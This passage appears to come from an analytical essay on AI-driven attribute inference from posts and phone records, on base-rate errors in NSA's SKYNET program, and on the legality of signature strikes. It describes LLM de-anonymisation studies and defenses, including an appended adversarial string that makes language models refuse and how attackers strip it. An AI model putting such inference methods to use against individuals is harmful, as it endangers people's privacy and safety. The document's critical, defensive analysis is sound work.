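One of the researchers' conclusions goes further than their data allow. They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool, the method would still find about 9% of the people who have a match, and nine in ten of its guesses would be right. In a search of 10,000 accounts, that means an average of 0.09 correct guesses and only 0.01 wrong ones, or one false match for every million accounts that have no true match. The researchers had only 5,000 such accounts to test, and even if the method made no errors on them, that would not show that errors are as rare as one in a million.

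Phone records may be revealing even without sophisticated analysis. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Mara's nightly calls and her drives to the province would supply four points within days. An agency would still need another record to attach her name to them.

### Who the studies leave out

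Most of these results come from people who volunteered, stated their politics in public or wrote a great deal. Hardly any include people who rarely post and list no party. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their users were more willing than average to signal their allegiance. The model can probably predict such people's allegiance more easily, since those who announce their party in one place are likely to write like partisans elsewhere.

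Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with earlier methods on 300 synthetic profiles, with comments written by language models. This protects real people and provides correct answers to check against, because the designers decide each character's age and job in advance. But a language model playing a 40-year-old nurse may mention the hospital more often than a real nurse would, and another language model may find that clue easier to spot.

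People's descriptions of themselves can also be wrong. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on comments by Reddit users who had stated their age, sex, country or personality type. They warn that people may misrepresent themselves online or share an account. On an American forum, people usually give false answers for privacy or mischief, but in a country at war, someone may lie about their allegiance to stay alive. Self-declared labels would therefore be least reliable where an agency most wanted to use them.

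It is unknown how well the methods work across countries and languages. Lee and colleagues studied only Americans writing in English, and note that the verbal signs of partisanship may differ a great deal elsewhere. There is even less research on inferring sexual orientation. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) found just seven studies that did so from digital traces, one of them on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. In the Australian study, telling the model about Australia's cultural context raised its accuracy on party from 39.9% to 41.6%. This hints that local knowledge helps a little, but Australia is an English-speaking country that is well covered in training data. What a model infers from a local news channel in Mara's province depends on how much text about the province it was trained on, and none of these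 studies measures that.

The largest gap is between inferring a trait and inferring an act. Party preference is a lasting attachment that people mention often, and a researcher can ask them about it. Carrying ammunition on a particular night may leave no trace in anything a person writes, and an agency cannot poll fighters to obtain the correct answers. It has to learn from the fighters it already knows about, who are mostly those it has caught or killed. The American team in Iraq that learned mainly from failed bombs had the same problem. A model trained on careless fighters may flag civilians who resemble them and miss careful fighters.

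Given enough text, a language model can often work out a writer's sex, home city or rough age, and can usually tell which side an American partisan is on. These studies do not show that it can identify members of an armed group. An officer who trusted a score of 0.87 for "supports the movement" because models had done well at telling Republicans from Democrats would be relying on a score whose accuracy nobody had tested.

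### Hiding the signal

People can try to remove the clues before they post. Avoiding the obvious ones does little, since gay men could be identified even if they had never liked a gay page, and ordinary anonymising software does only somewhat better. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted every place, name, organisation, date and age it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on plain statements. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest. Those hard cases depended on slang and context, which the software did not recognise as personal information.

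*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to make it harder to infer personal traits from someone's writing. In its method, TRACE, one model infers a trait from a draft and explains each step of its reasoning. A second model then rewrites the words that reasoning depended on, and the cycle repeats up to five times. On real Reddit posts, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%. An earlier method, which also rewrote text in response to a model's guesses, cut it to 41%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 70 labelled traits, so the difference between the two methods may be partly chance, but both clearly worked better than leaving the text unchanged.

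The rewriting makes text blander. In one of the researchers' examples, a man recalls his teenage love of James Bond and pictures himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. The rewritten version describes a person in a city who enjoyed some famous movies, and the model that had guessed he was male now guessed female. The rewritten texts scored about 87% for preserving meaning and readability on the researchers' automated evaluation, but a forum full of such posts would be dull, and few people would run every remark about a film through the process.

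Their companion method, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and appends a string of characters that makes a language model decline to answer. On real posts, it reduced the accuracy of the open models they tested to between 0% and 7%. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers did not apply RPS to closed systems such as GPT-4o. An attacker can also easily weaken the defence by first asking another model to clean up the text. When the researchers simulated this, accuracy on two of the open models rose to 24% and 34%, compared with 54% and 57% with no defence.

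A person has to protect a post before publishing it, but an agency can store the post and analyse it again whenever a better model appears. The comments in the 2023 Reddit study dated from 2012 to early 2016, when the people who wrote them had no reason to expect this kind of analysis. Rewriting posts also cannot disguise what phone calls, purchases or movements reveal. Lermen and colleagues therefore assign some of the responsibility to platforms, which could limit bulk access to users' posts and detect automated copying. They are pessimistic about AI companies blocking misuse, because each step resembles ordinary work such as summarising a text.

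### Why differential privacy does not stop inference

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical guarantee of privacy, and it may seem an obvious remedy. It protects people inside a dataset when someone publishes statistics or a model computed from it. Suppose that D is a dataset that includes Mara's record and D′ is the same dataset without it. A computation M that involves some randomness is differentially private if, for every possible result s,

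Pr[M(D) = s] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = s],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so Mara's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% likelier. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to their figures, and an outsider who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether she took part.

Suppose a research institute surveys the province under this guarantee and reports that people who follow two particular news channels tend to support the movement. Nobody can tell from the report whether Mara answered the survey. But anyone who can see that she follows both channels can apply the finding to her, even if she has never heard of the survey. Differential privacy deliberately allows general patterns to be published, because finding them is the purpose of the research. Attribute inference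 requires only a general pattern and the person's own records, and Mara's public posts were never part of the protected calculation.

An older standard, k-anonymity, has a similar limit. It requires each record in a released table to match at least k − 1 others on the details that could identify someone. Lermen and colleagues note that its designers, like those of differential privacy, had structured databases in mind and did not account for an attacker who can read free text and reason about it.

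People could instead add false data to their own traces. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) showed that software could infer traits such as age, country and drinking habits from the playlists that people share on music services. Adding dummy playlists to users' accounts lowered the software's F1 score by about ten points on average. Faking calls and journeys would take much more effort than adding a playlist, and in Mara's province the false ones might look more suspicious than the real ones.

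### A test that would settle more

A convincing field test would start with a random sample of residents in the place where an agency planned to use the predictions, including people who seldom post. Researchers would establish each person's allegiance separately from the online data, perhaps through confidential interviews, and record the software's predictions before seeing the results. They would have to let the software output "neither" or "cannot tell", and score those outputs too.

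They would also need to compare it with simpler methods, such as always giving the most common answer, which nearly matched the Australian result on party, or guessing from age and home town alone. If software that had processed years of Mara's messages did no better than a guess from age and home town, its scores would reveal little more than where she came from, and a list based on them would be a list of people from her province.

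A separate test would need to compare inferences about people's conduct with verified records of what they had done. Repeating it some months later, once people knew what the software looked for, would show how quickly fighters and frightened civilians changed their habits.

The main obstacle to testing whether software can infer allegiance in a war is that researchers would need a list of who supports whom to check its answers, and either side might seize that list. Researchers could reduce the danger by working in a peaceful country with several languages and strong regional parties. That would show whether the software stays accurate when the language changes and whether it detects anything beyond a person's home region, but not whether it can detect allegiance to an armed group.

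## How many of the people a profile flags are the wrong ones?

Suppose a field test went well, and the army in Mara's country now knows its program's error rates. The program flags 80% of the people who have the trait it looks for and 5% of the people who lack it. If it flags Mara, the chance that she has the trait still depends on how common the trait is.

Suppose 300,000 of a million adults in her home province support the movement. The program flags 240,000 supporters and 35,000 other people, so 87% of the people on its list are supporters. Suppose the army then uses a program with the same error rates to look for the movement's 5,000 fighters among the same million adults. It flags 4,000 fighters and 49,750 other people, so only 7% of the people on this list are fighters.

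### The formula

Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the trait, and it depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of the population with the trait. The program catches a share s of those people, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags. In a population of N people, it correctly flags sNp and wrongly flags fN(1 − p). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

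precision = s p / (s p + f (1 − p)).

When the trait is rare, 1 − p is almost 1, so precision depends on how the false positive rate, f, compares with s p, the share of the population that has the trait and is flagged. If the two are equal, about half the people on the list are there by mistake. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical paper on mass screening, similarly finds that reliability degrades once the number of innocent people flagged is comparable to the number of real targets caught, and collapses when it is much larger.

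People often overlook the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on how people rely on AI advice, uses the familiar example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease.

### Fifty-five million phones

Intelligence agencies rarely disclose their error rates, but a leaked NSA presentation, *SKYNET* (2012), contains some. The agency's analysts were looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They had identified seven phones they believed couriers used, and they had metadata from about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They used the metadata to compute 80 measures of how people called and travelled.

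The analysts used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each of the seven courier phones, they trained the classifier to tell the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, then checked how highly it scored the one they had left out.

The classifier's false alarm rate was 0.18% when its threshold was set so that it missed half the couriers. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) observes that a spam filter with that rate would be exceptionally good. Across 55 million phones, however, a rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008% means about 4,400.

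Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not give. The table applies the formula to three assumed numbers of couriers, with the profile catching half of them each time.

| Real couriers (assumed) | Couriers caught | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

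With 100 couriers and the lower false alarm rate, 50 of the 4,450 phones on the list would belong to couriers. With 10,000 couriers, slightly more than half of the listed phones would. A figure of 100 seems more realistic, because a few leaders in hiding had good reason to trust as few messengers as possible.

### How rare false alarms would have to be

The formula also gives the false alarm rate that an agency would need for a chosen precision, P:

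f = s p (1 − P) / (P (1 − p)).

Suppose the agency wants nine in ten flagged people to be real targets, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and the program catches half of the real targets. Then f, the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, can be at most about 0.5 × 0.00001 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.00000056, which is about one in 1.8 million. In a population of 55 million, the program would catch 275 of 550 targets and could flag no more than about 31 other people. The false positive rate in the NSA's better result was about 144 times this limit.

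Proving that a program had reached such a rate would also be hard. If a test on n innocent people produces no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, by a common statistical rule of thumb. An agency would therefore have to test the program on about 5.4 million people it knew to be innocent and get no false alarms.

An agency could raise the threshold for flagging people and accept that it would miss more targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models an agency that flags anyone who matches at least a certain number of suspicious criteria. As that number rises, innocent people drop off the list very quickly. Past a certain point, real targets drop off quickly too, and the share of flagged people who are real targets may rise slowly or stop rising.

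### What the test could not show

Seven phones are too few to show what share of couriers the program would catch. If it found four of the seven, the true share could plausibly lie between 18% and 90%. The NSA counted pairs of phone number and SIM identity, so the seven may not represent seven people. If some of the couriers worked together, holding back one phone for testing would leave similar phones in the training data, making the test easier than finding a courier unconnected to them.

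The lower false alarm rate is also based on only eight phones, which is 0.008% of 100,000. The uncertainty for a count that small is about 35%, according to a formula in Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes on why data-mining projects fail. The true number of false alarms could therefore easily be 3,000 or 6,000 instead of the estimated 4,400, even if the test had no other flaws.

The analysts assumed that the randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people. If there were only 100 couriers in Pakistan, this would do little harm, because a sample of 100,000 phones would probably include none of them. If there were 10,000, the sample would include about 18, and a program that caught half of them would flag nine, which is more than the eight phones the analysts counted as false alarms. Nearly all of the supposed false alarms might therefore have been couriers, so the table's 53% figure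 is unreliable and could be much too low. The slides describe no attempt to find out who used those phones.

The analysts also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already monitoring them, whereas a random choice would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It shows that the program could find phones like those that already interested the agency, but the NSA monitors people for many reasons, and some of the descriptions on the list do not fit an al-Qaeda courier. According to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

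The added phone numbers may also partly explain the count of 21, since only five of the top 500 were tasked before the analysts used them. People who appear in intelligence reports are likely to be under surveillance already, and the analysts had kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A program trained on those examples would tend to rate similar travellers highly. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts removed the added numbers from the 55 million before counting.

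Another of the analysts' measures, the mean reciprocal rank, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14 when they added the extra numbers. It is the average of one divided by each held-back courier's position in the ranking, so it would be 1 if every courier came first. If the average covers the seven phones, one phone in second place and six far down the ranking would be enough to produce 1/14.

The random forest was also the best of several methods the analysts tried on the same seven phones. A simpler method, which looked for phones close to the couriers' average behaviour, had false alarm rates of 20% to 43% while missing half the couriers, compared with 50% for random guessing. The random forest is probably the better method, but the best result from comparing several methods on so few examples is partly luck.

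### The highest-scoring traveller

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* says that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being a courier, but the slide ranks him first only among people who had travelled to both cities.

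Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received several of bin Laden's taped messages. Letters from bin Laden's compound suggest al-Qaeda's leaders saw him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. In one, bin Laden told his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions for a documentary. A reporter who meets men in hiding may well travel and make calls much as their messengers do, so the program could have measured his behaviour correctly and still been wrong about him.

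The suspicion of Zaidan does not seem to have started with SKYNET. The slide gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, which led The Intercept to conclude that the government probably already had a file on him. The NSA declined to explain the listing. If Zaidan was on the list because of his contacts, the listing and the SKYNET score would both result from his job. An officer who followed Deeks's advice and checked the score against other intelligence could then mistake the listing for independent confirmation.

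Zaidan was alive and giving interviews three years after the date of the slide. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said he feared that someone else might now kill him and let America take the blame. He also pointed out that he had published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad, where anyone with an objection could have asked him.

### A target list or a list of leads

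In February 2016, the technology news site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes his central criticism. Ball said that there were very few known terrorists for the model to learn from, and that if the NSA had used the same records to train and test it, the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit". He was more measured with SC Magazine, a computer security publication. He called random forests a good algorithm, but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

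Ball's criticism is conditional, and the analysts did hold back each courier phone from training in turn. They may not have done the same with the ordinary phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes a test in which the program learned from six couriers and all the ordinary phones, then had to find the seventh courier among them. If that is accurate, Ball's criticism applies to the false alarm rate, because a random forest can come close to memorising its training examples and so would have made fewer mistakes on those ordinary phones than on new ones.

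Martin Robbins replied to these reports in The Guardian. He questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's results to decide whom to target, according to the Just Security article *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. The slides are consistent with his doubts, since they describe a ranked list of phones that might deserve attention and mention no strike. Outsiders calculated the figure of 99,000 by applying the test's error rate to the whole country, and nothing in the slides suggests that the NSA ever treated that many phones as belonging to terrorists.

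Robbins's reply does not settle what happened to the list afterwards. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reports that metadata often helped to identify drone targets. According to Just Security, programs such as SKYNET were probably one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. No public evidence links any particular death to SKYNET's scores, and the NSA has not published anything that would rule out such a link.

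The error rates mean different things for these two uses. *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university. Rudmin supposed that 300 million Americans included 1,000 terrorists, and that NSA surveillance flagged 40% of the terrorists and 0.01% of everyone else. Only 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists, and he concluded that the system was useless. One of Schneier's readers replied that investigating about a hundred people to find one terrorist sounded rather useful.

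The reader had a point, which is easier to see if the formula is written in odds:

odds that a flagged person has the trait = odds for anyone in the population × s / f.

For SKYNET at the lower false alarm rate, s / f is 0.5 / 0.00008, or 6,250. If there were 100 couriers, an analyst would have one chance in 550,000 of finding one by picking a phone at random, and about one in 89 by picking from the flagged phones. That would greatly help someone decide which files to open next, but if the flagged phones were used as a list of people to attack, about 88 of every 89 people on it would not be couriers.

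The NSA's analysts probably took the base rate into account, since they reported how many of the top 100 and top 500 phones were already under surveillance, which is a way of judging a list when real targets are rare. This weakens the claim in The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) that SKYNET's errors came from ignoring the base rate. The danger is greater later in the process, when an officer may see a name and a high score without knowing how many names were wrong. Even if the list were used only for leads, the agency would be looking into the lives of 88 innocent people for each courier it found.

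### What a better model cannot supply

Models have improved greatly since 2012, and a modern one could probably get a lower false alarm rate from the same phone records. But it would still have to learn from labelled examples, and an agency's labels record whom it suspects. Programs trained on American arrest records have the same problem. A better model also learns errors in the labels more efficiently, so if analysts label a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda, it will become better at flagging journalists.

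Collecting more data on everyone does not produce more confirmed couriers either. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, argue that machine learning on bulk data is unlikely to pinpoint terrorists in order to prevent attacks, partly because their characteristics are so diverse. A handful of known cases cannot represent such a varied group, however capable the model trained on them.

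The base rate can change even if the program doesn't. Suppose most of the fighters in Mara's province cross the border, and their number falls from 5,000 to 500. The program now flags 400 fighters and about 50,000 other people, and its precision drops from 7% to less than 1%. Someone who checked only the program's error rates would not notice. The error rates can also change, for instance if a new checkpoint makes ordinary people travel by the routes that fighters used to take.

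An agency can measure precision without knowing the base rate by investigating a random sample of the people it has flagged and counting how many have the trait. Israeli intelligence reportedly did this for Lavender and put its error rate at about 10%. The investigators need evidence that did not go into the score, or they will only confirm the behaviour that produced it, such as Mara's phone calls to the province every evening. They also need to repeat the check whenever the threshold or the situation changes.

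Publishing the results would help outsiders judge such systems. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on the screening of air passengers, argues that the public should know the false positive rates of surveillance systems. It also suggests that the European Union's AI Act could require developers to warn the agencies using their systems to expect many false positives. A warning that gave only the rate would be easy to misread, because few people would realise that 0.008% can mean 4,400 wrongly flagged phones.

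## Can a pattern of behaviour make someone a lawful target?

Whether a pattern of behaviour can justify an attack depends first on what it shows people are doing, and then on how reliably it shows this. A perfect list of the movement's supporters in Mara's province would have 300,000 names, and the law of war would still protect everyone on it who does not fight. The United States has the best-documented record of attacking people based on their patterns of behaviour.

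### Attacks on unnamed people

A signature strike is an attack on people whose names are unknown, chosen because their behaviour fits a pattern. A personality strike targets a named individual.

In early 2008, President George W. Bush made signature strikes easier by relaxing the rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. American operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. They could strike a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes*, a geographer's account of the practice, reports that a CIA official told Barack Obama the agency could see men associated with terrorist activity without always knowing who they were. Obama replied that this was not good enough. But he let the strikes in Pakistan continue, and in April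 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to carry them out in Yemen.

Obama personally decided whether to strike the named people on the government's kill list, but lower-ranking officials could approve signature strikes, even though the government knew less about the people those strikes targeted.

Signature strikes made up most of the campaign. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% were leaders or organisers important enough for the government to have known their names beforehand.

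The government never published its signatures. Press reports and researchers mention men travelling in convoy or carrying weapons, people loading a truck with what looked like bomb-making material, and people who crossed a border repeatedly in a short period. State Department officials reportedly joked that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought it had found a training camp. Many of these signatures describe what a drone's camera could see, unlike a profile built on posts or purchases. Analysts also used phone records, and both methods treat resemblance to known militants as evidence.

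Attackers who know a target's name can still misidentify him. In September 2010, aircraft in the Afghan province of Takhar attacked a convoy that was supposed to be carrying Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official. They killed Zabet Amanullah, an election agent for a parliamentary candidate, and nine campaign workers. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network investigated and concluded that the military had confused the two men after relying too heavily on phone data. "We were not tracking the names," one of her sources said, "we were targeting the telephones." The NATO-led force insisted that it had killed the right man.

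### Rules that each president could change

In May 2013 Obama signed the Presidential Policy Guidance, which covered strikes outside areas the government treated as active war zones. It required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, which is hard to show for an unidentified person.

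The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that Obama had exempted CIA strikes in Pakistan from the requirement of an imminent threat. That January, the CIA had struck a suspected al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. It had not known they were inside.

Donald Trump dropped the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat in 2017 and allowed strikes on low-ranking fighters. In 2022 Joe Biden required the president's approval to target a person outside recognised war zones. Trump's second administration loosened the limits again in 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders wider authority to order such strikes. The campaign against alleged drug boats is the clearest public evidence of what the United States permits in practice in 2026.

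All these rules were policy, which a president can change by signing an order. The underlying law changes much more slowly.

### Membership and direct participation

In a war between a state and an armed group, people can lose their protection from attack either by belonging to the group's fighting force or, as civilians, by taking a direct part in hostilities. The most influential account of both is the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which does not bind states.

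The guidance counts people as members only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have this role before firing a shot. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight. The ICRC rejects family ties and abstract affiliation as tests of membership because they are prone to error and abuse. If Mara's aunt were a commander's mother, that would not make either woman a member.

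Some lawyers find the test too generous to armed groups. They point out that an army's cook is a lawful target at any moment, and argue that an al-Qaeda cook should not be safer. The lawyer Michael Schmitt objects that an attacker could be certain that a man belongs to the group and still have to spare him. The United States uses a broader test of "functional membership", which asks whether someone receives and carries out orders within the group. American judges developed this test in cases about detention, and one of them thought it could cover people who house or transport fighters but not an al-Qaeda doctor with no place in the chain of command.

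Comparing an armed group's cook to an army cook raises a fair point about equality between the two sides, but an army cook wears a uniform and appears on a payroll, while the group's cook may be a villager who feeds any armed person who arrives. Under a broad test, an analyst would have to tell people who help willingly from those who help out of fear, and phone records are poor evidence of the difference.

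Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, made the opposite criticism of the ICRC. The treaties remove a civilian's protection only "for such time as" the person takes part in hostilities, and Alston feared that targeting people for a continuous role would allow attacks on someone who had already quit.

Anyone who is not a member loses protection only through specific acts. As Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains, an act must meet three requirements:

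- Harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- Link to the conflict: the act is designed to support one side to the detriment of the other.

Suppose the flood relief fund that Mara supports secretly passes money to the movement. The money may eventually buy rifles, but several other people must act before anyone fires one, so her gift fails the test of direct causation. It also fails the third test because she was paying for flood relief. If she drove ammunition to fighters in the middle of a battle, she would probably meet all three. She would lose her protection while she prepared for the trip, made it and returned, and then regain it. The experts the ICRC consulted could not agree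 on exactly when preparation begins.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists factors for a commander to weigh instead of adopting these tests. The factors include how much an act contributes to one side's military action, and the manual treats civilians as possible targets if they substantially help an enemy sustain combat. Some American lawyers argued on this basis that the drivers who carried the Islamic State's oil to market were lawful targets. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, defends the manual's approach and argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity.

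Support for an armed group often leaves records, such as payments, deliveries and phone calls, whereas a night attack may leave none. A definition of participation broad enough to include such support therefore makes data more useful for finding targets and puts more civilians at risk.

Just Security sees no reason in principle to treat a program's output differently from an informant's report, since either may be wrong. It warns that metadata shows who people associate with, while the legal question is what they do, and that analysts may gradually substitute one for the other. The ICRC guidance similarly warns that nobody can reliably determine whether civilians who are not currently preparing an attack have attacked repeatedly before and intend to do so again. A score that forecasts Mara's conduct is therefore no evidence that she is taking part in hostilities now.

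### Heller's fourteen signatures

In a 2013 study in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, Heller identified 14 signatures that the United States apparently used, and asked whether each would make someone a lawful target if the operators had the facts right. He treated the quality of the evidence as a separate question.

| Heller's judgement | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp |
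| Dependent on further facts | Training to join al-Qaeda; running a training camp; armed groups travelling towards fighting; "facilitating" terrorism; rest areas |
| Inadequate | Being a man of military age in a certain area; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such an area |

The signatures in the first row are acts closely tied to fighting, or places that an armed group uses for it. Those in the last row concern who people are, where they are and whom they meet. The rows do not separate camera evidence from data, and a phone call could in principle reveal someone planning an attack. But the records in Mara's file resemble the last row, because her calls home, her drives and her choice of news channels show where she comes from and whom she knows.

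"Facilitating" is a vague word, and whether someone may be attacked can depend on what it covers. Guiding fighters to a target or bringing them ammunition in battle counts as direct participation, but much other help only sustains the war effort and does not count. Similarly, a "rest area" could be a barracks, which an army may attack, or a family's house where fighters occasionally sleep.

Heller may be too permissive about weapons. He reasons that a truck full of weapons is a lawful military objective, so its driver's death may be lawful collateral damage. The ICRC guidance, however, treats transporting weapons as indirect participation unless it forms part of a specific operation. The driver may therefore be a civilian, whose death an attacker must weigh against the value of destroying the truck. In a country as heavily armed as Yemen, seeing a rifle in a truck would not be enough to establish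 that the truck is moving weapons for a war.

An adequate signature is also useless if the operators are wrong about what they see. In 2010 a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles on a mountain road in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for more than three hours. Geographical Imaginations describes how the crew interpreted cylindrical objects as rifles and adolescents as men of military age. Helicopters then attacked, killing at least 23 civilians, including women and children.

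The law does not require an attacker to know a target's name, though some critics assume it does, and soldiers in most battles know none of their enemies' names. Jelena Pejic, a lawyer at the ICRC, makes this point and adds that the attacker must have enough evidence that the person is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

Heller found some signature strikes lawful under the law of war and others plainly unlawful. He also concluded that most of the strikes that the law of war permits would violate human rights law. In a UCLA lecture, he added that signature strikes abroad can also violate the other state's sovereignty. In *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, Heyns, Akande and colleagues argue that a drone strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it, so a strike that hits a genuine fighter can still be unlawful if the attacking state had no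 right to use force in that country.

### What to do in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I protects a person whose status is in doubt, but it does not define doubt as a percentage. States have objected to a strict reading of this rule, and the ICRC has concluded from their objections that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack. It also says that states have hardly addressed the question for wars against armed groups, where profiles are most likely to matter.

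The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status and warned that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. Under the manual, commanders had to decide in good faith on the information they had.

In July 2023 the Pentagon revised this passage. The manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. An officer with no information about a man can therefore no longer treat him as a target by default. The new wording does not specify how strong the information must be, so a commander could still argue that a high score "indicates" that someone is a fighter.

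The list of supposed fighters in the previous example shows why that argument would fail. 7% of the people on it were fighters, so if an officer knows nothing about a man except that he is on the list, the odds are about 13 to 1 that he is a civilian. Even if about half the people on the list were fighters, the officer would have as much reason to think each man a civilian as a fighter.

The way officials count the dead can hide mistakes in targeting. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under this method, almost every strike looks accurate. If analysts then used the dead men's phone records as examples of militants, they would train the next program to look for similar men.

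According to Just Security, intelligence agencies spend far more on identifying targets than on verifying who is a civilian, and a family's ordinary life goes unreported. A commander will therefore usually have more material supporting suspicion than contradicting it.

### Grounds that can never count

A person's ethnicity, religion, political opinion or sexuality cannot make them a lawful target. None of these is a function in an armed group or an act of hostility, so none meets the tests for losing protection, however strong the evidence for them.

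Other rules lead to the same conclusion. In wars against armed groups, Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment of people who are not fighting, without distinction based on race, religion, sex or similar criteria. Human rights law forbids discrimination based on political opinion, among other grounds, and the UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as also forbidding discrimination based on sexual orientation. A widespread or systematic campaign of killing people for belonging to such a group can be a crime against humanity. If the killers intend to destroy an ethnic or religious group, it can be genocide.

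A fighter does not gain protection by belonging to a minority, but greater accuracy does not justify a discriminatory selector. Suppose all 5,000 of the movement's fighters belong to an ethnic group that makes up 200,000 of the province's million adults. Belonging to that group raises a person's chance of being a fighter from 0.5% to 2.5%, so a program that used ethnicity would be more accurate than one that did not. But 97.5% of the group would still be civilians, and a person's ethnicity would not show what that person had done.

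By the same arithmetic, a program that nobody designed to discriminate can end up relying on a forbidden trait through stand-ins such as language or home town. Repeated border crossings may look like a militant's habit, but they are also ordinary for a family that lives on both sides of the border.

People make this substitution too. The Predator crew in Uruzgan took the men's prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. "Seriously, that's what they do," one of them said, although prayer is too common in Afghanistan to distinguish the Taliban from other people. A briefing on sex and drone strikes on the website of PeaceWomen, a women's peace programme, reports that American officials did not deny presuming that unknown men killed in strikes were militants, a presumption that treats sex and age as evidence of combat.

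An army could look for proxies for ethnicity or religion by comparing how often its program wrongly flags civilians in each group. If it flagged 1% of civilians in one group and 8% in another, group membership would probably be affecting the scores. To run this test, the army would have to record the traits it claims not to use and know who the civilians are. Passing the test would not make the list lawful, because the army would still need evidence of what each person was doing.

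### The boats

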